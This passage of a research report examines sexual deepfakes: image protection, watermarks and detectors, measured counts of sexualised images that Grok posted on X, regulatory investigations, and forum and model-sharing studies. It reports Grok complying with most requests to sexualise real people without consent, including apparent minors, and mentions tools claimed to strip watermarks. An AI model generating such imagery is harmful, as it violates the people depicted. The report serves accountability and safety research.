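| Hardened, medium | 3% | 49% | 9% | 55% | 0.19 |
| Hardened, strong | 2% | 10% | 2% | 16% | 0.42 |

The main result of 3.3 per cent comes from the faint version, which fails after the compression and resizing that the researchers used to simulate how social media sites process uploads. The hardened versions are designed to withstand this processing. The strong one holds up well, but it alters the photograph about eight times as much by this measure, and many people would not want to post the result. Software for removing such protective patterns considerably weakened even the strong version.

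### Models that the protection was not built for

The owner of a photograph cannot know which model an abuser will choose. A pattern that *VETO* built for one version of FLUX.2 kept the success rate at 6 per cent or less on four other versions, including a smaller model, but these models are all closely related. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on a different protection method, found that earlier methods did not stop editing by proprietary models, even those methods designed to work across models. Protected photographs that spoiled the output of a FLUX model on the researchers' own computer still produced high-quality pictures on commercial services.

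Results for face swapping are more encouraging. In *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours*, Yam, Guo and Lau (2025) built protection using one face swapper and tested it on another. The similarity score fell from 0.389 to 0.197, while earlier methods left it between 0.340 and 0.388. Their main test is less informative because swaps from unprotected photographs scored only 0.119, so there was little likeness to remove. The method in *Beauty and the Beast* (2026) also carried over to two other face swappers but had limited effect on a third.

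The best figure comes from *Phantom* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The Samsung team aimed its pattern at face-recognition models rather than any particular face swapper. In tests on three face swappers, up to 98.2 per cent of swaps no longer matched the person in the photograph. The protection probably carried over because many face swappers use a face-recognition model to capture identity. The team also reports that the protection lost little after compression or resizing. But software judged the matches, and someone who knows the subject may still recognise a face that software does not.

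A more basic problem is that the owner must choose the pattern once, before posting, while an abuser can wait for a better model or process the picture first. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* finds that most tests of protection assume an opponent who adapts little or not at all, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce. Protection also does nothing for photographs already online or posted by a friend or a school. *VETO* needs about 70 seconds per photograph on a data-centre chip, so few people could run it themselves. A platform could protect every portrait after its own compression, which would avoid one cause of failure, but it would have to pay for the computing and persuade users to accept slightly altered pictures.

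### Signed records and invisible watermarks

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record describes where a picture came from and how people have edited it, and the signature reveals unauthorised changes. Google DeepMind's SynthID instead places an invisible pattern in the picture itself, and a matching detector looks for it. Fernandez (2026) points out in *Filigrane IA* that neither proves that a picture is true.

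C2PA works only if the camera or generator writes the record, editing software updates it, and websites keep it and show it to viewers. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record. SynthID requires less cooperation, because only the generator has to add the pattern and only the person checking needs the detector. An explainer from the marketing news site PPC Land says the pattern is meant to survive changes such as cropping, compression and screenshots.

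OpenAI now uses both in ChatGPT Images 2.5, but acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance". Neither is permanent, and EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, notes that people have made tools that they claim remove SynthID watermarks.

Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). The company has let users remove its visible mark since August, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026), so viewers may not notice that a picture is marked unless someone suspects it and checks.

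Checking whether AI made a picture has become easier. Google announced in 2025 that anyone could ask its Gemini app whether Google AI had made or edited a picture (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). In October 2026, it opened a separate checking site that also recognises pictures from its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the site bars bulk queries, so it suits a journalist or victim with one picture better than a platform with millions.

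Rijo also stresses that a clean result does not prove that a person made the file. Suppose a school receives 100 suspicious pictures, 60 of them fake, and only 10 of the fakes come from services that use the watermark. Even a perfect watermark detector would flag only those 10. Of the other 90 pictures, 50 would be fake, so a clean result would lower the chance that a picture is fake only from 60 to 56 per cent. Operators of undressing services have no reason to add a watermark, even where the law requires one, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave it out.

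### Detectors in the laboratory and in circulation

A deepfake detector can be used on a picture that has no watermark or record of its origin. It is a model trained to tell real pictures from synthetic ones, often from irregularities that people overlook. It doesn't need the cooperation of the person who made the picture, but it may miss fakes from generators unlike those in its training set.

The benchmark *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues published in 2025, shows that detectors can be much less accurate outside the laboratory. The researchers collected 1,975 images, along with video and audio, from social media and from users of a detection service. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For images, the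 AUC of leading open-source detectors was 45 per cent lower than on earlier benchmarks, enough to bring a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

Newer image generators have made detection harder. In 2026, Leng and colleagues gave harmless prompts to seven image generators and ran four detectors, two of them commercial, on the 14,000 resulting pictures. The detectors had more trouble with pictures from multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system, than with pictures from diffusion models. Retraining a detector on the newer pictures helped, but the improvement carried over poorly from one multimodal model to another. Developers therefore need to retrain detectors regularly, and they can do so only after obtaining examples from each new generator.

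Some detectors, such as the one Shchekotov and colleagues released for ALADDIN, avoid the problem by detecting images from only one model. Unlike a watermark, such a detector doesn't rely on the user leaving a marking step switched on. But if it finds nothing, the picture may still come from another face swapper. An investigator would need many of these detectors, and developers of abusive tools are unlikely to release one for their own tools.

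A detector's usefulness also depends on which pictures it checks. For example, a detector might catch 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine pictures. If a platform uses it to scan every upload and one in 1,000 is fake, only about 2 per cent of the flagged pictures will be fake. If the platform scans only pictures that people have reported, and half of those are fake, 95 per cent of the flagged pictures will be fake. The detector could therefore help moderators handle complaints even if it is unfit for automatic removal.

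### Harm that does not depend on deception

Labels are most useful when the harm comes from someone believing the picture. An employer may reject a job applicant after seeing a fake photograph of her taking drugs, and a label can prevent that if the employer sees it before deciding. In identity checks, detection can stop the harm completely, because a bank can reject a swapped face before it opens an account.

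Sexual deepfakes are different because much of the harm remains even when everyone knows the picture is fake. Suppose a boy circulates a fake nude picture of a classmate with a clear "made with AI" label. The other pupils know from the label that the body is not hers, but they have still seen her in a sexual picture she never agreed to, and she still has to sit in class with them. If the boy meant to humiliate her, he didn't need to fool anyone. He might also point to the label as proof that it was only a joke.

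A label can still help the victim in such a case. It may make it easier for her to convince her parents or a future employer that the picture is not a photograph of her, and a blackmailer loses some power if people will not believe the picture. But a label cannot undo the humiliation, and pictures shared in a private group may never reach anyone who would check them. Detectors have a similar limit, according to Yao and colleagues, because the harm has usually happened by the time someone identifies the fake.

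### Tracing, removal and evidence

Labels and detectors may be more useful after a victim complains. A watermark can show which company's service produced the picture, and that company may have records that identify the account. The company can then suspend the user, answer a police request and find out why its filters failed. A signed record may also show how someone edited the picture, if the record is still attached. This works less well when the picture came from an open-weight model, because the picture may have no watermark and there may be no account to trace.

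A platform that forbids non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can remove a picture and look for copies without determining whether AI made it, so removal should not depend on a detector's result. Requiring proof that AI made the picture would force victims to rely on tools that often miss fakes.

Whether an intimate picture is real or AI-generated matters more as evidence when the accused disputes it. Someone who shares a real photograph may claim that it is an AI fake, perhaps hoping for a lighter penalty or to make the victim seem unreliable. The absence of a watermark would not disprove that claim, because many generators don't add one. A valid signed record from the camera would be stronger evidence that the photograph is real, but the victim would need the original file. A watermark is evidence that AI made or edited the picture, but it doesn't show who asked for the picture or whether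 the person in it consented.

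## Measurements of a live service: Grok on X

The best evidence of how often the public misuses an image generator comes from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. Laboratory tests and developers' own test prompts cannot measure this. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Grok's account on X posts its images publicly, so outsiders could collect and count them, which is rarely possible with a hosted service.

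### How photo editing came to X

The fullest chronology is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. People could use Grok in three ways: by mentioning the @Grok account in a public thread on X, where it would post a picture; through a chat window inside X, known as Grok on X; or through standalone Grok, a separate app and website. Pictures from the @Grok account were public by default, while others could see those from the chat window or standalone Grok only if the user shared a link.

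Grok began generating images in August 2024, at first with another company's model. In March 2025, xAI let users request images from the @Grok account, and about a month later it let them request edits to existing images. A new model, Grok Imagine, followed in July and was better at keeping the person in a photograph recognisable. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to images on X, including those posted by others. The button took users to the standalone website, where they could edit the image and post the result on X.

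X and xAI say they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. The largest increase came three days later, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that the @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The button for the new feature had already been available for a week when the surge began, so publicity probably contributed at least as much to the surge as the feature did.

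### The restrictions that followed

The companies say that on 8 January xAI limited image generation through the @Grok account to paid X subscribers. xAI says that it also blocked requests to the account that day for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. Other sources date the subscriber limit to 9 January, when Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone app still let people generate images without subscribing.

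X announced a broader restriction on 14 January. The @Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. X would also block users from generating such pictures through the account or the chat window on X, but only in places where this was illegal, the German broadcaster DW reported. The announcement did not cover the standalone app and website, though xAI later told the Canadian investigators that it had extended its protections to both on 14 January.

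By June, xAI had also closed the image and video section of standalone Grok to people who didn't pay, and limited how much they could generate in the chat section. xAI said it had become better at detecting requests to remove or alter clothing, and pictures showing minors. That month, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described an investigation in which the magazine WIRED had found these deepfakes still available through Grok. The links stopped working afterwards. Some of the pictures may have dated from before the later restrictions, so the finding is better evidence that xAI was poor at removing existing pictures than that its filters were failing to block new ones.

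### Four counts of the same account

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, published the most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

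Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether those pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

Bouchaud (2026) made an earlier count in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images requested by about 8,500 users and used Google's Gemini to classify the people in each image and what they were wearing. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and estimated that 85 per cent of its images were sexualised, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*.

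| Source of the count | Dates | Pictures examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, revealing clothing or sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
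| Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's output | Sexualised images | 85% |

The estimates of 3.0 million and 1.8 million are compatible, because CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. Conger and colleagues' method may also have missed more sexualised pictures. Their article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, apparently the second of their two models. In the comparison of ready-made filters described earlier, that tool missed more than two-thirds of the sexual pictures. It must have missed a smaller proportion here, because correcting for a miss rate that high would put the share of sexualised pictures above 100 per cent. If it caught 70 per cent of them and raised no false alarms, the true share would be about 59 per cent.

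### Sampling error is the smallest problem

If a random sample of n pictures contains a share p of sexualised ones, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For CCDH's main estimate, p is 0.65 and n is 20,000, so the margin is about 0.7 percentage points. Across 4.6 million images, this gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children has a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 and is less precise because it rests on only 101 images.

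These ranges assume that the classification was perfect. If s is the true share of sexualised pictures, r the classifier's recall and f the share of other pictures that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = r · s + f · (1 − s)

If the classifier missed 10 per cent of the sexualised pictures and made no other mistakes, the true total would be about 3.3 million. If it caught them all but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other pictures, the true total would be about 2.8 million. Either error would shift the total by much more than the sampling margin of 30,000. Such error rates are realistic, since the automated judges that Alam and colleagues checked did about as badly.

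Mistakes about age have a proportionally larger effect. Each picture in CCDH's sample represents about 231 on X, so mistaking ten young-looking adults for children would add about 2,300 to the estimate. In another sample of the same size, Bouchaud reviewed the pictures of people who seemed to be 18 or younger, about 2 per cent of the total, and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, less than a third of CCDH's 101. Chance can't explain so large a difference, but the two studies also used different dates and definitions.

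Bouchaud checked the other classifications by manually examining 100 images. The results matched the automated ones, but a sample that small has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Swimwear and consent

The definition of "sexualised" affects the totals more than any classifier error of this size. CCDH included people in swimwear, so its 3 million could include holiday pictures, advertisements or the image of Musk in a bikini. But excluding swimwear would also leave out the kind of edit that caused the outcry, such as when someone has Grok take a photograph of a colleague in office clothes and put her in a bikini. Someone who sees only the resulting picture cannot tell whether she requested it herself.

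None of the four counts had data on consent. The closest substitute is Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. About 95 per cent were replies, and 97.5 per cent of those were by someone who had not written the original post, so roughly 93 per cent of the mentions were made under someone else's post. However, many of these people were asking Grok ordinary questions, while about a quarter or more wanted a picture. The figures suggest that users mostly edited other people's photographs, but they do not measure how often.

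The totals also count images rather than victims, and one photograph could lead to dozens of edits. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the images showed. Public figures appeared in only 6 per cent of Bouchaud's sample, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

Later writing sometimes drops these qualifications. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images. CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. It covers sexualised images that appeared to show children, including some in swimwear, and not all of these would meet a legal definition of CSAM. Even a far lower number could still represent a severe failure.

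The counts also leave out some harm. They cover only public posts, and counts of nudity or swimwear would not include images that remove a Muslim woman's hijab. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) points out that this can violate her in a similar way.

### What the fall in mid-January shows

AI Forensics took another sample of the @Grok account's images on 13 and 14 January. Fewer than 10 per cent showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. The brief doesn't give the sample size, but with even 500 images the margin of error would be below 3 percentage points. The fall was real, at least among the images that AI Forensics could collect.

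The number of such pictures depends on both the total number of pictures and the share showing people in minimal attire:

number in minimal attire = total pictures × share in minimal attire

Limiting image generation to paying users mainly reduced the total number of pictures. Verified users, who mostly pay, made 22 per cent of pictures before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. If they had kept generating at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78 per cent. The share of pictures showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53 to 10 per cent, so the number of such pictures would have fallen by about 96 per cent. These two estimates are only illustrative, because no daily count has been published for the days after the limit.

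The block on sexualised requests that xAI says it introduced on 8 January is a more likely cause of the fall in the share than the payment requirement. Requiring payment would by itself reduce the share only if paying users wanted different pictures from other users. The wider block that X announced on 14 January came too late to explain much of the fall, because the second sample was complete or nearly complete by then.

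Several other things changed in the same few days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and X suspended some accounts. Users may have tired of the trend, stopped asking for pictures they expected Grok to refuse, or moved to the app. X was also searching for and removing pictures. Most of the pictures in the first sample were still online when Bouchaud collected them, so faster removal in January could have lowered the measured share even if Grok had generated just as many.

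Grok's images also changed in content. Conger and colleagues found that after the block it mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. If Gemini did not count those clothes as minimal attire, part of the fall came from Grok switching to them.

X's own figure is less favourable than AI Forensics' measurement. In March, X told the Canadian investigators that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada did not accept this as proof that the measures worked, because X had not disclosed its starting number and people could still make such pictures. X may have counted different things from AI Forensics, and better detection can raise the number of recorded violations.

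### The app and website

The fall was measured only on X. On 20 January, AI Forensics reported that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals, and that pictures from the app and website were far more explicit than those from the public account. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and reported images of suspected minors to the French authorities. Euronews covered the results in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026).

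These conversations cannot show how common such use was, because outsiders could see only those whose users had shared a link, and these users may differ from others. Some of the content may also have shown consenting or invented adults, because the standalone service had offered an adult-content mode since August 2025. Nobody outside the company could count the private pictures, and xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful deepfakes from standalone Grok. How much of the abuse moved from X to the app is therefore unknown.

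Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person pictured had not agreed, and sometimes added that the person was vulnerable.

Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67 per cent) on 27 and 28 January. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the results are weak evidence that Grok improved between the two rounds. They are much stronger evidence that the protections xAI says it applied everywhere on 14 January did not work reliably. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request.

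The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so their test does not show how Grok would have handled those requests. It does show that Grok's behaviour was avoidable, because safeguards in three rival systems detected the same requests, and Grok sometimes detected them too. Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases.

Repeating a test with fixed requests would best isolate the effect of a restriction, because changes in users' habits would not affect the results. The Reuters test began on the day of the main announcement, so it has no earlier baseline. Ofcom planned a similar test for February and March, using accounts and devices under its own control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Its October update on the case gives no results from that audit.

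### One photograph and a short instruction

Limiting users to one input image would not have prevented the edits that caused the scandal, because those edits needed only one photograph and a short text prompt.

Removing the text box from photo editing would have blocked the usual method of abuse, but it would also have restricted harmless editing, as described earlier. A narrower rule would let users edit only pictures they had posted themselves. This would probably have stopped much of the casual abuse, because so many people prompted Grok under someone else's post. It would have done little to stop someone willing to take a few extra steps, and it would not have protected photographs on the standalone service.

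When X put an editing button on other people's pictures, an abuser no longer had to save a photograph, find a tool and upload the picture. If the abuser asked the @Grok account for the edit, the result also appeared directly under the victim's post, where her followers could see it.

### What xAI says

xAI and X maintain that CSAM and NCII have no place on their services, and that they take all reasonable steps to prevent both. Their terms forbid sexualising children and depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. They told the Canadian investigators that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that Grok's users act for personal and artistic purposes. They do not check whether the people in photographs have consented. When Reuters sent detailed questions, xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

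The companies also attribute the December surge to "adversarial users" who evaded the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Some users clearly did this, but evasion doesn't explain the scale of the problem. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, and the most common words in Bouchaud's collection included plain references to clothing and its removal. The Reuters reporters even told Grok that the person in the photograph had not consented.

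xAI did have safeguards before December. It used classifiers on requests and results, and lists of digital fingerprints that identify known CSAM. A fingerprint list works well against copies of an existing picture, but a newly generated picture is not on the list. The classifiers had to catch everything else.

The companies also missed the problem in their risk assessments. X's privacy assessment covered an older image model, and X did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, reasoning that the account was just another way to reach the same service. The Canadian investigators disagreed, because the account published its results to everyone who could see the thread. xAI had considered malicious use, but it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a low risk and had not considered that large numbers of people might request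 them at once.

Vergnolle found similar gaps in the reports that X files under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, and in one it classed the spread of CSAM on X as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites press reports of internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

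### Where the investigations stand

In June 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The Office rejected the argument that only the users were responsible, since the companies had built, hosted and profited from the tool. It called the complaint well-founded but unresolved, because the companies had not shown that their newer safeguards worked.

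The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that. They refused, but agreed to its other recommendations, including annual independent audits, and promised quarterly reports with statistics. Those reports could eventually provide the missing measurements of standalone Grok. When it announced the finding, the office also called for powers to fine companies and issue binding orders.

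The British investigation remains open. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act does not cover every AI chatbot, which limits what Ofcom can do about standalone Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including NCII and CSAM. Ofcom dropped the part about children's access to pornography for now, after X fixed a fault, not directly related to Grok, that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted material.

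Ofcom has made no finding on X's illegal-content duties and hopes to publish another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Union opened its own case on 26 January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. It had no outcome by 3 December, the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. AI Forensics argued in January that the Digital Services Act did not reach Grok's separate app and website. Vergnolle disagrees, and considers each version of Grok either part of X's service or a related system that X should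 have assessed. French prosecutors and California's attorney general also opened investigations in January.

Several lawsuits seek to hold xAI responsible. Women are suing over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and a federal judge in California declined to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another suit, over sexual images of people as children, had gained new plaintiffs and also named Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, Huo (2026) reported in July in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. A third alleges that xAI reuses abusive pictures to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court has ruled on that allegation.

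xAI has taken its own argument to court. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, it was the company's first such case against a user.

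## Studies of the communities and tools that produce deepfakes

Grok's public posts were unusually easy to count. Many other sexual deepfakes come from private computers, undressing websites and forums where people make them for one another, and no single company has a record of them all. Researchers have to count what is publicly visible, such as forum posts, downloadable models and shop fronts.

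### A forum that takes requests

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 3,661 threads, containing 80,366 posts, from one section of a large anonymous forum. The collection covers the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Users there typically post an ordinary photograph of someone and ask for a sexual version, which other users make, usually for free. The team identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes.

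| Kind | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scene synthesis (still pictures) | 13,539 | 56.2% |
| Undressed photographs | 2,363 | 9.8% |
| Videos | 8,203 | 34.0% |

The table has no separate row for face swaps. If the software recognised a face-swapped picture as AI-made, it would have counted it as scene synthesis.

The team also found 16,876 requests, about 410 a day. For 22.6 per cent of them, a deepfake of the same person appeared in the same thread. The true share of requests fulfilled is probably higher, because the face recognition used for matching can miss hidden or unclear faces and producers may have sent some results privately.

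### How reliable the count is

The threads contained nearly 50,000 pictures and videos, so software did most of the sorting. One model filtered out the pictures that were not sexual, and a commercial detector classified the rest as AI-made or real. Such a detector can miss undressing because it changes only part of a photograph, so the team trained another one to find undressed pictures among those the first had classified as real. A system built on Google's Gemini then labeled each item by whether it showed a celebrity. The team checked some of these steps by hand.

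| Step | Sample checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding undressed photographs | 42 pictures | No errors |
| Treating every video as a sexual deepfake | 200 videos | Over 98% AI-made and sexual |
| Telling celebrities from other people | 100 pictures | 88% correct |
| Recognising requests | 200 posts | 95% correct |

The perfect score for undressing is weak evidence, because a detector with a 7 per cent error rate would still get all 42 pictures right about one time in twenty. If a detector with that error rate had also examined 10,000 genuine sexual photographs, it would have wrongly flagged about 700 of them, which is a large number compared with a total of 2,363.

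The study counted all 8,203 videos after checking 200, but the resulting error is probably small. If only 95 per cent of the videos were sexual and made by AI, the total would be about 400 too high. The study did not test whether the people in the videos or pictures were real, so both counts may include some invented adults. These are probably a minority, since people on the forum post photographs and ask for edits, but the study does not measure their share.

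### Videos made to order on MrDeepFakes

An earlier study looked at MrDeepFakes, a more commercial community that combined a site for watching sexual deepfake videos with a forum for commissioning them. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, and *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines what followed.

For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023, without downloading any videos. The site then held 42,986 videos, which had drawn more than 1.5 billion views. The videos' labels named 3,803 people. The researchers looked up the 1,942 who appeared most often and found that 95.3 per cent were women, mostly actors and musicians.

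The site's rules allowed only celebrities, defined as people with at least 100,000 followers on one of several social networks, or 200,000 on TikTok. But 271 of the 1,942 people (14 per cent) fell far short of this, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them. Two users had uploaded more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, few of whom had many followers.

The forum had 830 threads offering to pay for a video. Buyers and sellers usually settled the price in private, but 58 posts mentioned one, and sellers asked for $87.50 on average. Prices ranged from $1 to $1,500. One buyer asked for a video of someone he described as his partner, and later thanked the seller for making it from a few photographs. Moderators did not remove the request, although it broke the rules.

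Han and colleagues could not see private deals and left out discussions in other languages. They also looked up only the people who appeared most often, so they may have missed many private individuals who appeared in a single video.

### How far abuse has moved to private people

On the anonymous forum, 55.8 per cent of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities (53.5 per cent of still pictures and 60.3 per cent of videos). Among requests, the share was 74.8 per cent. Cui, Wu and Zhang counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so the others should be mostly private people.

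The paper's summary contrasts the 55.8 per cent with "only 4.7% in prior studies", which would be a twelvefold rise, but it doesn't name those studies and the figure does not appear again. The 4.7 per cent probably comes from the MrDeepFakes study. If 95.3 per cent of the people checked there were women, 4.7 per cent were not, but that does not measure how many were celebrities. The closest figure in that study is the 14 per cent who fell short of the site's own threshold, which was at least ten times higher than the one in the newer study.

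The two communities also had different rules. MrDeepFakes banned videos of private people, while the anonymous forum let users request anyone. The forum would therefore probably show a higher share of private people even if nothing had changed between 2023 and 2026. Cui, Wu and Zhang argue that earlier research overlooked private people because each of them appears in only a few pictures, which rarely leave the original thread. If so, some of the apparent shift is abuse that already existed when the earlier research was done.

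Some shift has probably happened all the same, because people no longer need large sets of pictures to make a deepfake. To measure it, researchers would have to apply one definition to the same community in different years.

The system's errors in recognising celebrities add further uncertainty. It was wrong about 12 per cent of the test pictures. If every error were a missed celebrity, the true share of deepfakes showing private people would be about 44 per cent instead of 56. Most of the errors probably were missed celebrities, because the team had instructed the system to name a celebrity only when it was very confident. Even 44 per cent would mean more than 10,000 deepfakes of private people in six weeks on one section of one forum.

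The percentages are also shares of pictures and videos, not of people. The forum's deepfakes showed 2,700 different celebrities, with about four items for each. The study gives no such count for private people, but there would have been about 3,400 of them if they had also averaged four items each.

### The models behind the pictures

The commercial detector also estimates which model made an image or video. It attributed 42.4 per cent of the synthesised scenes to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 per cent to FLUX. It attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, a family of video models that can animate a single photograph. The study does not report whether these estimates were tested, and it excludes undressed photographs because the detector handles them poorly.

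All three are open-weight model families. Wan's developers say they removed inappropriate material from its training data, but people have since fine-tuned it to make sexual videos. Controlled experiments found the same weakness in models trained on filtered pictures.

Because undressing websites can run open-weight models too, the figures can't show how much of the forum's output people made at home.

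SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, accounted for 36.4 per cent of the pictures of celebrities but 18.2 per cent of the pictures of private people, probably because many downloadable versions of SDXL already contain a particular celebrity's likeness. A private person's likeness usually has to come from an uploaded photograph, as expected from the channel argument.

### Downloadable models of real people

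For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted the models on a popular site for sharing image models that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

They labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX by hand, based on the names and descriptions on that site and on a general repository for machine-learning models. About 2,080 depicted a real, identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those people were women. The site for image models hosted 1,884 of these versions, and the general repository hosted 197.

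At the time, the general repository prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. The other site banned suggestive pictures of real people, but its rules mainly covered the sample pictures on display, so someone could upload a model of a real woman as long as the samples weren't suggestive. This difference in rules may explain part of the gap in numbers, although the second site also attracts more people who make pictures.

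Download counts don't show how people used the models. A single download may have produced harmless fan art or thousands of sexual pictures. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), but the site banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The researchers did not run any of the models, and they could not count models that people had shared privately or left untagged.

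Users in the forum study had shared working links to 4,216 models. Publishers described 1,451 of the models as sexual, and 864 of these depicted a specific person. Nearly all of those people were female celebrities.

People also offer money for new material. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined public rewards that users of a model-sharing platform offered for fulfilling requests. Nearly half of the requests were for adult content, and the deepfake requests targeted about nine women for every man. Only three people who backed a deepfake request claimed the likeness was their own.

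### How much comes from a few people

Cui, Wu and Zhang describe the forum as relying on a small group of active producers. They identified 61 producers who posted under a consistent name and had each made at least five deepfakes. Together they made 4,981 deepfakes, about 21 per cent of the total, and the most prolific made 780.

These producers started the five threads that drew the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific producer opened a new thread. Seventeen of them gave others technical advice. Six of the ten most active set rules about whom people could request. Some producers accepted requests only for private individuals, or favoured requests that gave the woman's name and her relationship to the person asking.

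But 91 per cent of forum posts were anonymous, so the other 79 per cent of the deepfakes could have come from a few dozen people or from thousands. The study therefore does not establish how concentrated production is.

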